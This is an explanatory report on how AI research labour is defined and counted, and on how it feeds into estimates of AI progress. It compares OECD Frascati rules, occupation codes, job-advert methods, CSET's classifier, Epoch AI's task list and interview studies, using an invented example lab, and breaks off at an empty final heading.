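# Defining AI research labour and measuring its contribution to AI progress

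## What AI research labour is and why its boundary matters

AI research labour is the human work of developing and improving AI systems. At a company that builds large language models, it includes proposing new training methods, writing the code to try them, keeping thousands of chips running while a model trains, assembling the data, and deciding which projects get people and computing power. Contractors outside the company do part of this work by writing and checking the examples that models learn from. Economists treat this labour as one of the main inputs to AI progress. Forecasters also need a figure for it, since AI systems now do some of the work and the companies that build them hope to automate much more.

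There is no agreed way to count AI research labour. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI research and development (R&D) as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". This includes data collection and even the design and manufacture of better hardware, when these improve AI. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI and excluded chip design because it is not part of their jobs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes research on safety and security, but would exclude business, marketing and legal staff from any headcount of researchers, along with staff who build products on top of existing models. Official statisticians use their own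 definitions.

### One project, from idea to result

Chan and colleagues, roughly following Owen, divide the work into four stages: choosing an idea, designing the experiment, running it and analysing the result. To see who does what at each stage, suppose a lab suspects that its language model wastes computing power by comparing every word in a text with every other word. Sparse attention, which uses less computing power, would compare each word with only a selection of the others. If the model performs just as well this way, the lab can spend less on training.

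The idea is mostly the responsibility of a research scientist, who reads earlier work, judges whether the saving is worth pursuing and decides what result would count as success. A research manager then decides whether to give people and chips to this project rather than another. The two jobs already overlap here, since Toner and colleagues list prioritising ideas and allocating computing power among scientists' typical tasks. Six of the eight people Owen interviewed stressed the importance of this stage, though their descriptions suggest that it takes little dedicated time.

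The second stage, "designing the experiment", also includes building what will be tested. The scientist decides to compare the old attention method with the new one, using the same data and budget. A research engineer writes the first working version, debugs it and later rewrites it to run fast at scale. One of Owen's interviewees expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Meanwhile, data workers assemble a set of long documents and write questions about them to test whether the model can still find a fact from fifty pages earlier. Some data workers are the lab's own staff, and others work for outside contractors.

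In the third stage, a research engineer can run a small test alone, but a large one also needs infrastructure engineers to share out the chips, watch for hardware faults and restart the run when part of the cluster fails. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt at a full task list for the field, puts this infrastructure work in its own category, along with keeping finished models in reliable service. Owen's interviewees who trained large models described infrastructure work as a serious challenge, and one of them kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs. Interviewees who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it.

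The team then works out what happened. The scientist asks whether costs fell because of sparse attention or because the new code made better use of the chips. The engineer checks whether any odd numbers come from a bug, data workers grade samples of the model's answers, and the manager decides whether to use the method in the next big model. An odd result can send everyone back to the first stage, and people move between stages constantly.

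### Titles, tasks and contributions

Counts of AI research labour tend to conflate job titles, tasks and contributions. A job title is the position an employer records. A task is a piece of work, such as fixing a bug, that people with different titles may do. A contribution is the difference a person's work makes to progress, which neither their title nor their tasks measure directly.

Job titles are a poor guide to the tasks people do in this field. One interviewee told Owen that "most positions in AI nowadays are a combination of research and engineering". Hours spent on a task are also a poor guide to contribution. In the sparse attention project, the scientist might spend a week on the idea and the engineer three months on the code, yet a bad idea would make the engineer's work useless, and an unnoticed bug would make a good idea look bad. Chan and colleagues suggest salaries, code commits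 and computing budgets as rough proxies for individual performance, but they acknowledge that crediting results to one person in a team is inherently difficult and that a breakthrough can follow a long period without results.

### Measuring progress and the help that AI gives

The usual measure of AI progress is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the inverse of the training compute (computing power) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a lab needed 100 units of compute last year and needs 50 this year for an equally good model, its algorithmic efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text, they estimate that efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Chan and colleagues point out that the compute needed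 for a given score can fall every year while the best score anyone can reach stays the same.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If one per cent more staff yields half a per cent more improvements a year, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is the same at every staffing level, it is the exponent on staff, so doubling the staff would multiply yearly improvements by 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

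With these two terms the relation between labour and progress fits on one line. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which new improvements depend on research labour and on the level of technology already reached, and then let compute for experiments limit progress as well. A simple version with constant elasticities is:

Ȧ = L^λ × E^μ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount the lab adds to it in a year, L is labour, and E is experimental compute, which is the compute used for research runs rather than for the released model. The exponents λ and μ are the elasticities for labour and compute. The last term is the effect of the efficiency already reached. When β is above zero, each further percentage gain is harder to find, so steady growth takes ever more labour or compute. Cunningham and colleagues do not commit to constant exponents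 and think the form of the true function is unclear. The formula is still useful for showing that headcount enters through L.

AI systems contribute to AI research labour by making people more productive. Uplift is how much faster or more productive a worker is when using AI, and it depends on which work is measured. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of what they produce. It expects the third to lie between the other two. For example, an engineer who uses AI to build a dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days has a huge uplift on a task she does now, but she would never have bothered with that task before AI.

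Research speedup is how much faster AI makes AI progress, and it is usually much smaller than uplift. Kwa (2026), giving his own view and not METR's, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding was half of a researcher's job, AI helped with nothing else, and a line of code is worth as much as before. Then a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs compute, which AI assistance does not supply. With an elasticity of 0.55 for labour, the research speedup is 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

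The 1.8 is only the speedup in R&D. In the essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses that better algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest. On that weighting, a 1.8-fold speedup in R&D makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. Every step in this estimate is uncertain (Kwa thinks extra verbosity in AI-written code could by itself bring the 2.8 down to around 2), but an eightfold rise in code is quite compatible with a 1.5-fold rise in the pace of progress.

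### An example lab

The lab and the numbers in the table below are invented. The numbers are full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | 100 | 120 | 1.2-fold |
| Research engineers | 200 | 360 | 1.8-fold |
| Infrastructure engineers | 100 | 240 | 2.4-fold |
| Data staff | 50 | 120 | 2.4-fold |
| Research managers | 50 | 60 | 1.2-fold |
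| All other staff | 500 | 1,600 | 3.2-fold |
| Outside data contractors | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3-fold |
| **Narrow count** (scientists only) | 100 | 120 | 1.2-fold |
| **Technical count** (the first five groups) | 500 | 900 | 1.8-fold |
| **Payroll count** (everyone the lab employs) | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2.5-fold |
| **Extended count** (technical count plus contractors) | 1,500 | 3,900 | 2.6-fold |

The lab's research labour therefore grew by between 20 and 160 per cent, depending on who is counted. The payroll count is the hardest to defend as a measure of research, because 1,100 of the 1,500 people it adds work in sales, product, administration and similar roles. But research would stop without people to raise money and hire staff, and the payroll count is often the only one available. Cunningham and colleagues warn that employee numbers may not match researcher numbers, and ask labs to publish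 the split between researchers and engineers. Without that split, they base their own figure for growth in research labour on estimates of total staff.

The choice of count changes how productive research appears to be. Suppose the lab found 100 usable improvements in year 1 and 200 in year 2. Improvements per worker rose by 67 per cent on the narrow count and 11 per cent on the technical count, but fell by 20 per cent on the payroll count and 23 per cent on the extended count. An economist would conclude that research is getting easier from the narrow count, but harder from the extended count. The choice also affects the measured return to research, which is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort.

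Some of the apparent change in productivity is a composition effect: output per worker changes because the mix of workers changes, even if no individual becomes more or less productive. Scientists made up 20 per cent of the technical count in year 1 and 13 per cent in year 2. If each scientist has two good ideas a year and nobody else has any, ideas per technical worker fall from 0.40 to 0.27, although every scientist is as inventive as before. Company records can be distorted in the same way. Anthropic's code figure is an average over everyone who wrote any code in the past twelve months, and Kwa observes that salespeople who took up coding would lower the average unless they wrote more than the average engineer.

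The share of research that AI has automated also depends on which count is used. Suppose that in year 2 AI systems do work that would otherwise take another 300 research engineers. That work is 25 per cent of all labour, humans and AI together, on the technical count and 7 per cent on the extended count. It is zero on the narrow count because none of it was scientists' work. But Toner and colleagues describe developers now using language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, and where this replaces outside graders, only the extended count includes it.

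The largest differences arise in estimates of how much faster progress would go if AI did the rest. Forecasters often convert computing power into an equivalent number of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI could generate in a day, divides by the 500,000 or so that a model produced on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, and gets some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The 500,000 figure comes from a benchmark that Chan and colleagues list among those that mostly test software engineering, so a "researcher-day" here is closer to a day of a research engineer's work than a scientist's.

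In the example lab, a far smaller AI workforce is enough to show the effect. Suppose AI adds the work of 1,800 people, compute stays fixed and the labour elasticity is 0.5. If only the 120 scientists count as the original labour, labour grows 16-fold and improvements come 4 times as fast. With the technical count of 900 people, labour triples and improvements come 1.7 times as fast, and with the extended count they come 1.2 times as fast.

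Estimating a separate elasticity for each count would not fix the calculation. If labour alone had produced the lab's doubling of improvements, its elasticity would be 3.8 on the narrow count, 1.2 on the technical and 0.7 on the extended. Using a count that omits the fastest-growing groups means attributing their work to the few people included, so the predicted gain from adding more of those people is enormous. The 16-fold figure also assumes that the 1,800 can do what scientists do. If they can only write code and look after training runs, the 120 scientists still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, and the speedup could be well below 4.

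## How official statistics and job classifications draw the line

Governments have counted research workers under shared rules since 1963, when national experts met in Frascati, Italy, and drew up a standard for surveys of research and development (R&D). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the 2015 edition, the *Frascati Manual 2015*. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, but statistical offices around the world follow the manual. National accountants also use its definition of R&D when they record research spending as investment. The manual predates large language models. The OECD has since published voluntary guidance for surveys of business R&D, with a possible revision of the manual in mind.

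### Five tests for the work

Under the Frascati rules, statisticians first decide which work is research and then count the people who do it. The OECD defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for existing knowledge. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

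The sparse attention project would normally pass. The method is novel if no other company uses it yet, and creative because it starts from an idea that isn't obvious. Nobody knows beforehand whether the model will perform as well with it, so the outcome is uncertain. The work is systematic because the lab plans it, gives it a budget and keeps records. The results are transferable if colleagues could repeat the experiment from those records. The lab doesn't have to publish anything, and a failed experiment counts as much as a successful one.

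To pass the novelty test, a company's findings must be new to the company and not already in use in its industry, and the OECD excludes copying, imitation and reverse engineering. Suppose a rival has used sparse attention for a year and kept the details secret. A lab that works out the rival's method may run exactly the experiments described earlier and improve its algorithmic efficiency by just as much, but the work fails the test. Official statistics could therefore leave out work that helps one lab progress without adding to what the industry knows.

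Under the separate rules for software, a project counts as R&D if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. Developing more efficient algorithms based on new techniques qualifies, but adding features to an existing program does not. Routine debugging counts only before the end of experimental development. A research engineer who fixes a bug in the first version of sparse attention is therefore doing R&D, but she usually isn't if she fixes a similar bug after the method has gone into a finished product.

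The OECD counts data processing as research only when it is part of a project to develop new ways of processing data. Running last year's filter over a new batch of web pages is routine, but building a better filter could be research. This rule alone would exclude most of the work of data staff, but the OECD also lists preparing materials for experiments and recording measurements among the tasks of research technicians. Data staff who build a test set for a particular experiment therefore have a good claim to be included.

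### Three classes of staff

The OECD sorts research staff into three classes. Researchers conceive or create new knowledge. Technicians carry out scientific and technical tasks using existing concepts and methods, normally under a researcher's supervision. Other supporting staff are the craft workers, secretaries, clerks and administrators who take part in research projects or directly support them. The class depends on what a person does on the project, whatever their job title, degree, seniority or contract.

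Research engineers could count as either researchers or technicians. The OECD lists preparing computer programs as a typical task for technicians, and developing software, models and techniques as a typical task for researchers. An engineer who codes a scientist's design would therefore be a technician, while one who invents a faster way to run it would be a researcher. Most engineers at an AI lab probably do some of both, so a company has a lot of freedom in how it classifies them in the survey. The OECD acknowledges that companies sometimes use whatever criteria are easiest to apply. A more detailed task list, such as the one Epoch AI has begun, would leave them less freedom.

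Managers who plan the scientific and technical side of the work count as researchers. Managers who deal with money and personnel count as supporting staff, but only if they serve research directly. For example, an accountant who works for a single research team counts, but a general accounting department that handles several teams' budgets does not.

The distinction between direct and indirect services also applies to computing, where it matters much more for AI. Dedicated computing for a research project is a direct service, but the services of a central computer department are indirect. In year 2 the example lab has 240 infrastructure engineers. If they all work inside research teams, the lab can report 900 research staff, leaving aside any secretaries and clerks. If the lab moves them into a central department, the figure falls to 660, even though everyone does the same work. Their wages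 stay in the lab's R&D spending, so spending per research worker appears to rise by more than a third.

Outside workers count as research staff if they are fully integrated into the lab's own research projects and the lab manages their work and has a say in who is chosen. If an agency can replace a clerk it supplies without asking the lab, the clerk is not part of the research staff, although the agency's fee still counts as research spending. Under these rules, a mathematician whom a lab picks to write test questions alongside its scientists would count, but the graders at a data company that sells the lab 50,000 graded answers would not.

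### Why the OECD counts full-time equivalents

The OECD asks for headcounts but prefers full-time equivalents for comparisons between countries. Full-time equivalents include only hours spent on R&D, so a full-time employee who spends 30 per cent of the year on research adds 0.3. Counting only people whose main job is research would miss part-time contributions, while counting everyone who does any research would overstate the total. In the example lab, if the 240 infrastructure engineers spent half their hours on R&D and the other half keeping a public chatbot online, they would contribute 120 full-time equivalents of research labour.

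One weakness of the measure is that nobody can count as more than one full-time equivalent, however long they work. If a lab's scientists went from 40 hours a week to 60, the lab would get 50% more of their time, but the official figure would stay the same.

The Frascati classes also cover every field of research, and official figures specific to AI tend to be in money, which does not show who did the work. For example, the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Impact on Employees*, reports how much American businesses spent on AI R&D in 2021, by company size. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* estimates AI investment in EU countries from national accounts, using patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics to judge how much of each category is AI.

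### Occupation codes and job adverts

Labour-market researchers usually count AI workers in one of two ways. In the occupation-based method, they pick the occupations that seem relevant to AI from a standard list, such as the US government's Standard Occupational Classification, and count everyone in them. They can then easily look up these workers' pay, education and location in official data, and because the classification changes slowly, they can track the count over many years.

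But occupation codes are too coarse to identify AI workers. A code for software developers covers people who maintain payroll systems as well as people who train language models, so the method overcounts. It also undercounts, because it misses anyone who develops AI in an occupation the researcher left off the list. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used this method in its earlier work and now describes the result as a measure of potential supply.

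The skills-based method identifies AI jobs by the skills named in job adverts. Lightcast, a company that collects adverts and workers' online profiles, keeps a list of AI skills, and an advert that names at least one of them counts as an AI job. Stanford's AI Index uses this rule. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, the list changes every year and the jobs counted include some in AI ethics and governance.

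This method responds quickly to new tools, but CSET points out that it also counts jobs that use AI only incidentally, and that a burst of excitement about generative AI can raise the count by itself. Some adverts are for "ghost jobs" that nobody intends to fill. The method also misses jobs that companies fill without advertising online, and it could miss an engineer who keeps a training cluster running if the advert asks for experience with networks and servers but names no AI skill.

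### CSET's AI development jobs

CSET proposed a narrower definition in April 2026, under which an AI development job is one that directly contributes to the technical development of AI systems and needs AI-specific knowledge, skills and abilities. This includes a project manager on a technical AI team but excludes a cloud database administrator, whose general infrastructure support needs no AI-specific expertise. To apply the definition, CSET built a classifier on 448 million US job postings from 2010 to 2024. The classifier uses each posting's title, duties and required skills, and it classified 91.67 per cent of the test postings correctly.

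The first counts followed in June, in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026). It found about 1.6 million AI development postings between January 2010 and February 2026, or 0.3 per cent of all US postings. In 2025 there were 331,445, or 0.8 per cent of that year's postings. It estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. CSET's old occupation-based method, applied to the same data, gave 80 million postings and nearly 28 million workers, so the change of definition alone reduced the estimated workforce 54-fold.

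The new figures are surely closer to the number of people who build AI, but the classifier's 91.67 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence for them than it seems. Experts labelled 1,023 postings by hand and wrote more than 60 rough rules, some of which used a language model. These rules were used to label 50,000 postings, on which the final classifier was trained. It was tested on only 108 postings and got 99 right. Of those 108, 45 were real AI development jobs, compared with roughly one in 300 of all postings by the classifier's own count. Because these jobs are so rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in every thousand ordinary postings, it would produce about 480,000 false hits, or 30 per cent of the 1.6 million.

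To estimate the number of AI workers from job postings, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita assume that the share of an occupation's postings that are for AI development also applies to the people already employed in it. For example, 52 per cent of postings for data scientists qualified, so about half of all data scientists would count as AI workers. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI roles. Postings reflect hiring, so the method would tend to overstate the number of AI workers in occupations where AI roles are growing faster than other roles.

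The labelling rules are also looser than the definition. For each posting, the experts asked whether the role contributed directly to technical development and whether it required technical AI expertise. A clear yes to the first question was enough to include the posting, and expertise mattered only when the contribution was doubtful. Because "technical development" here includes the engineering work of scaling and deploying a model, an infrastructure engineer who does that work is counted even if the advert asks for no knowledge of AI.

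"AI systems" here also includes applications built with AI, so a programmer who builds a bank's customer service chatbot on someone else's model could be one of the 519,000. This broad definition is reasonable for a government that wants to know how many people can build things with AI, but it is much too wide for counting AI research labour.

### The headcount rule of Chan and colleagues

The bank's programmer would not count under the rule that Chan and colleagues propose for leading AI companies. The rule excludes people who build products on existing models, as well as business, operational, marketing and legal staff. Companies would report the remaining staff by seniority and team, separating people who train new models from those who work on trust and safety. Personnel departments already hold most of this information.

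The count is meant to show whether AI is taking over research. Fewer researchers could mean that AI is doing more of the work, and also that fewer people can oversee it. But Chan and colleagues warn that headcount also changes with funding and strategy. It could even rise as automation advances, as long as the tasks still done by humans delay the rest of the research.

They do not say whether to count infrastructure engineers or data contractors. A company could treat the people who run its computing cluster as "operational" staff and leave them out. Yet the research stages that Chan and colleagues describe include collecting datasets and running large experiments, which is the work these two groups do. Two companies with identical staff could follow the rule in good faith and report very different numbers.

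### The example lab under each definition

The table below applies each definition to the typical duties of the example lab's staff. Product engineers fall under "all other staff" in the lab's accounts, but they have their own row here because the definitions treat them so differently.

| | Frascati Manual | Occupation codes | Skills in adverts | CSET | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
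| Research scientists | In, as researchers | In, if the list has their code | In | In | In |
| Research engineers | In, as researchers or technicians | In, with most other programmers | In | In | In |
| Infrastructure engineers | In if they serve research directly, out if in a central department | Depends on the code | In if the advert names an AI skill | In if they help to train, scale or deploy models | Unclear |
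| Data staff | In if they serve an experiment or develop new methods | Depends on the code | In if the advert names an AI skill | Engineers in, graders doubtful | Probably in |
| Research managers | In, as researchers | Depends on the code | In if the advert names an AI skill | In | Probably in |
| Product engineers | In only if the work passes the five tests | In, with most other programmers | In if the advert names an AI skill | In if they build AI applications | Out |
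| Sales, legal and central administration | Out | Out | In if the advert names an AI skill | Out | Out |
| Outside data contractors | In only if the lab chooses them and they work inside its projects | Depends on the code | In if the advert names an AI skill | Doubtful | Unclear |

Every definition includes scientists and research engineers, except where an occupation code is missing. The definitions also disagree about product engineers, but this is easy to settle because product engineers belong in a count of people who build things with AI, not in a count of people who improve the AI itself. Infrastructure engineers and data contractors are harder to classify. Leaving out infrastructure engineers lowers the growth in the lab's technical headcount from 1.8-fold to 1.65-fold, while adding contractors raises it to 2.6-fold.

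### Infrastructure engineers

The best reason to include infrastructure engineers is that large experiments would fail without them. The OECD's list of technicians' tasks includes operating, maintaining and repairing research equipment, and an AI lab's main research equipment is its computing cluster. Leaving these engineers out would also mean missing any automation of their work, just as the narrow count misses the automation of research engineering.

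One argument against counting infrastructure engineers as research labour is that much of their work produces no new knowledge. The OECD normally excludes troubleshooting from R&D, since it mostly leads to minor changes to standard equipment. Counting these engineers also risks counting the same input twice. A lab that rents its chips from a cloud company pays for some of that company's engineers through its computing bill, while a lab with its own data centres has similar engineers on its payroll. If economists count infrastructure engineers as labour, the second lab seems to use more labour and less compute, even when the two run identical experiments.

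These objections are reasons to count infrastructure engineers carefully more than reasons to exclude them. The technical count should include the hours they spend on research runs but not the hours they spend serving customers. Their department should make no difference, which is a good reason not to copy the OECD's rule about central departments. Comparisons between labs that rent chips and labs that own them will still need an adjustment.

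### Data contractors

Contractors who write training examples directly affect how good the model is, and some have expertise that the lab's staff lack. A doctor who writes difficult diagnostic questions and explains the answers does more for the model's medical ability than most of the lab's employees. The OECD notes that organisations bring in outside research staff for knowledge and skills they don't have. It would be odd to count the engineer who loads those examples into the training set but not the doctor who wrote them.

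But many contractors grade answers according to fixed instructions, and it is hard to argue that such routine work meets the creativity test. The lab may not know who these contractors are or how long they worked. If the data company also reported them as its own research staff, they would be counted twice, a problem the OECD warns about with leased workers in general. The contracts may also be short. The lab's 3,000 full-time equivalents could be 60,000 people who each worked ten days in the year. The OECD generally leaves out anyone who spends less than a tenth of a working year on research, or about 20 days, so the official figures could omit all 60,000.

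Contractors make up 77 per cent of the example lab's extended count, so changes in that count mostly reflect how much data the lab is buying. The OECD recommends reporting internal and external research staff separately, which seems right for AI companies too. Readers can then include contractors when estimating how much human work AI has replaced, and leave most of them out when counting the people looking for better training methods.

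## Task lists and interviews on what AI research work consists of

A lab's headcount and job titles can stay the same while the work changes substantially. Suppose a lab employs 360 research engineers two years in a row. In the first year they write most of their code themselves, and in the second they spend most of their time checking code that AI has written. To see this change, someone studying the lab could go through a list of tasks and ask who does each one, how long it takes and how much AI helps.

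A task list also makes forecasts easier to interpret. Epoch AI points out that forecasters mostly extrapolate easily measured quantities, such as computing power or METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete. The benchmarks behind the time horizon leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear test of success. With a full task list, forecasters and readers could check which parts of the job a higher score covers.

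### The US database of occupations

Economists usually take their task lists from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies and found that most research on how AI affects work relies heavily on this database.

O\*NET's closest entry to a researcher at an AI lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". In the sparse attention project, that description covers the scientist choosing the idea, the engineer writing the code and the infrastructure engineer restarting a crashed run. If AI took over only the coding, nobody could say whether it had automated this task. Epoch AI sees the same problem with nearly every other O\*NET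 task, and the database has no finer level of detail.

This is understandable, because the database has to cover the whole economy and predates language models. But an economist who uses it to estimate how far AI could automate AI research can rate the work only in very large pieces.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

In June 2026 three Epoch AI researchers published a first list of tasks for AI R&D alone. It appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter for informal pieces, which do not necessarily reflect the organisation's views. The researchers compiled more than sixty tasks from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a short reference entry, lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

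The researchers split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They divided work more finely where it needs research taste, which is skill at choosing what to pursue and at reading the results, because people disagree about how AI will affect such work. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the training that follows a model's first pass through a huge body of text. They considered sorting tasks by stage of training, but then tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared several times.

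The Run category has three parts. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation runs for problems and fixing any that occur. Hardware operations means keeping large clusters of chips working, in use and quick to recover from faults. Inference reliability means keeping the models that customers use stable and fast.

An infrastructure engineer might do all three in one day, rescuing a training run in the morning, replacing faulty hardware in the afternoon and fixing the public chatbot at night. If the lab recorded her hours under the three headings, it could count the morning's work as research and exclude the night's. It would still have to divide the afternoon's hours between research and other work, perhaps by the share of the cluster that was running experiments.

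The researchers then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it. A companion document contains the full list. The table below explains each rating, with invented examples for the task of watching a training run.

| Rating | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | An engineer watches the graphs alone |
| 1 | Helps now and then, without changing how people work | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
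| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the overnight logs and she looks for the fault |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction, while a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI traces a crash to one chip and drafts a fix, and she decides what to do |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises and approves | AI diagnoses each problem and proposes a restart, which she approves |
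| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run going for weeks and nobody checks |

The researchers call these ratings "quite subjective" and hope that others will find better methods, such as benchmarks inside the labs. Averaging the ratings would add another problem, because the scale only ranks levels of automation, and going from 3 to 4 may not save as much labour as going from 0 to 1. For example, an engineer who has to check every restart carefully may save very little time at level 4.

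A more basic problem is that automated research may not follow human workflows. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarise key findings, which AI systems may not need if they have other ways of communicating. Whole categories of task could also become unnecessary. Suppose an AI system tested ten thousand variants of sparse attention and kept the best, where a scientist would have picked one promising idea. Picking an idea would still have a low rating, since AI never learned to do it, but the lab would no longer need it done. The researchers accept that their list could miss such a change completely and would then need rewriting.

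### What researchers said in 2024

For his 2024 study, Owen interviewed eight people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience. He spoke to each for an hour and asked them to describe a typical day. He had found them through recent publications, professional contacts and referrals. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs, two were in open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up.

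The eight interviewees were too few and too close to the interviewer to show how a whole lab divides its time, though their answers can show what kinds of work exist. Only four of them had helped develop leading large models. The invitations went to researchers and research engineers, so people who only run clusters or grade data were unlikely to be included.

All eight interviewees said that engineering and debugging were important and could take a lot of time. One thought that debugging, broadly defined, took up about 70 per cent of coding time. The more senior interviewees did less of this work because they had moved towards managing other people. Another interviewee described "babysitting training runs" as very labour-intensive, and another said that creating and curating datasets took significant effort. Six said that communication, mostly informal conversations within a project, was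 important, and seven mentioned studying other people's work.

This time is hard to divide into categories because one task can involve others. A researcher coding an experiment may get an odd result, form a hypothesis about its cause and design a second experiment to test it. An observer could record this work as coding, debugging or forming hypotheses. For this reason, Owen could not quantify planning time.

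The interviewees also disagreed about how much time one task takes. They considered a test in which an AI system replaces a model's attention method with sparse attention, retrains the model and measures the result. One had spent at least a month on different versions of sparse attention, and said that AI able to do such work would automate 60 per cent of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five of the eight were closer to the first view and three to the second, so an average would describe hardly any of them.

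Their views on what AI could take over in the next five years differed by type of work:

| Work | Prospects for automation, as seen in 2024 | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a first version, debugging | Easier | Takes a lot of time, and even fixes for simple errors help |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
| Organising large training runs | Unclear | Much of the know-how is missing from AI's training data |
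| Making code more efficient, improving datasets | Unclear | Mixed opinions of AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Detailed planning of experiments | Unclear | Disagreement about how formulaic it is |
| Choosing research directions | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Analysing results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning about new situations, and high reliability |

Two interviewees expected AI agents to write and run whole experiments from plain descriptions within five years. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest effects. One called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent from an AI assistant pretty optimistic. Anthropic's later report of an eightfold rise in merged code suggests the cautious interviewees underestimated how quickly coding would change, even if much of the extra code is less valuable than the old code.

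One interviewee warned that hours automated could be a poor guide to the effect on progress, which might be much greater or much smaller than the hours suggest. It could be smaller if researchers learn from the work they hand over. Another interviewee told Owen that writing the code yourself, and noticing every decision you have to make, is part of doing good research on something new. A researcher who skips that step may understand the results less well and choose a worse experiment next. The effect could be greater if a short task prevents a much larger waste of resources. For example, an AI system that spots a mistake in the training data might save two hours of checking and prevent a month of wasted computing.

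### The CSET workshop

In July 2025 CSET held a closed day-and-a-half workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner and colleagues say in their workshop report that there is too little research for a widely accepted picture of what AI R&D consists of. They offer a simple division between research scientists and research engineers, much like the one in the sparse attention project. But their engineers also watch experiments for crashes and collect or generate data, while in the sparse attention project infrastructure engineers and data workers did those tasks.

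Toner and colleagues then try to fit Owen's categories into this division between scientists and engineers, but the categories fit poorly. They class "designing experiments" as scientists' work, but Owen's category includes coding and debugging the experiment, which they assign to engineers. Anyone who added up hours by category name would therefore credit scientists with most of the programming. Toner and colleagues also class "analysing results" as engineers' work, but they assign the interpretation of unexpected results to scientists.

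Much of what these lists have in common goes back to the eight interviews in Owen's study, so their broad similarity doesn't independently confirm that they are right. Chan and colleagues also base their four stages on that study, and Owen gave feedback on the 2026 task list.

Toner and colleagues exclude fundraising, hiring, buying computers and managing office space from the core of AI R&D, but a lab that automated all its research tasks could still have to wait for someone to buy chips.

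Participants disagreed about what would happen as AI took over more tasks. Some expected AI to automate a growing share of the work, with each advance helping it past the next obstacle. On this view, a 20 per cent boost to productivity could become a tenfold and eventually a thousandfold one. In another version of this process, the share still grows, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, and progress levels off.

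AI could instead take over coding and experiments but be unable to devise whole research programmes or operate data centres. Progress would then depend on how fast humans do the rest. If AI did half of a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish at most twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

In the last model, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of human work. This would make a fixed task list misleading. Suppose AI does 30 of 60 tasks this year and 40 next year, but researchers take on 25 new tasks in between. The automated share falls from 50 to 47 per cent, even though AI does more. The workshop report sensibly suggests tracking changes to the list as evidence in their own right.

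The main disagreement is over whether the tasks that AI has already taken over resemble those that remain. People who expect slow progress say that AI does best on tasks that are unusually easy to specify and grade, so its success on them is little evidence of how it will do on the rest. People who expect fast progress say that many apparent obstacles come from poor software tools, which companies will soon improve. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this, because each side can explain away evidence against its view.

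As a partial solution, they suggest ranking AI R&D work in levels, from software and hardware engineering, through conducting experiments and having ideas, up to strategy and leadership. They would then track how quickly AI moves up the levels. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They also warn that there may be little sign of progress at the top until shortly before full automation.

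### Logging researchers' time

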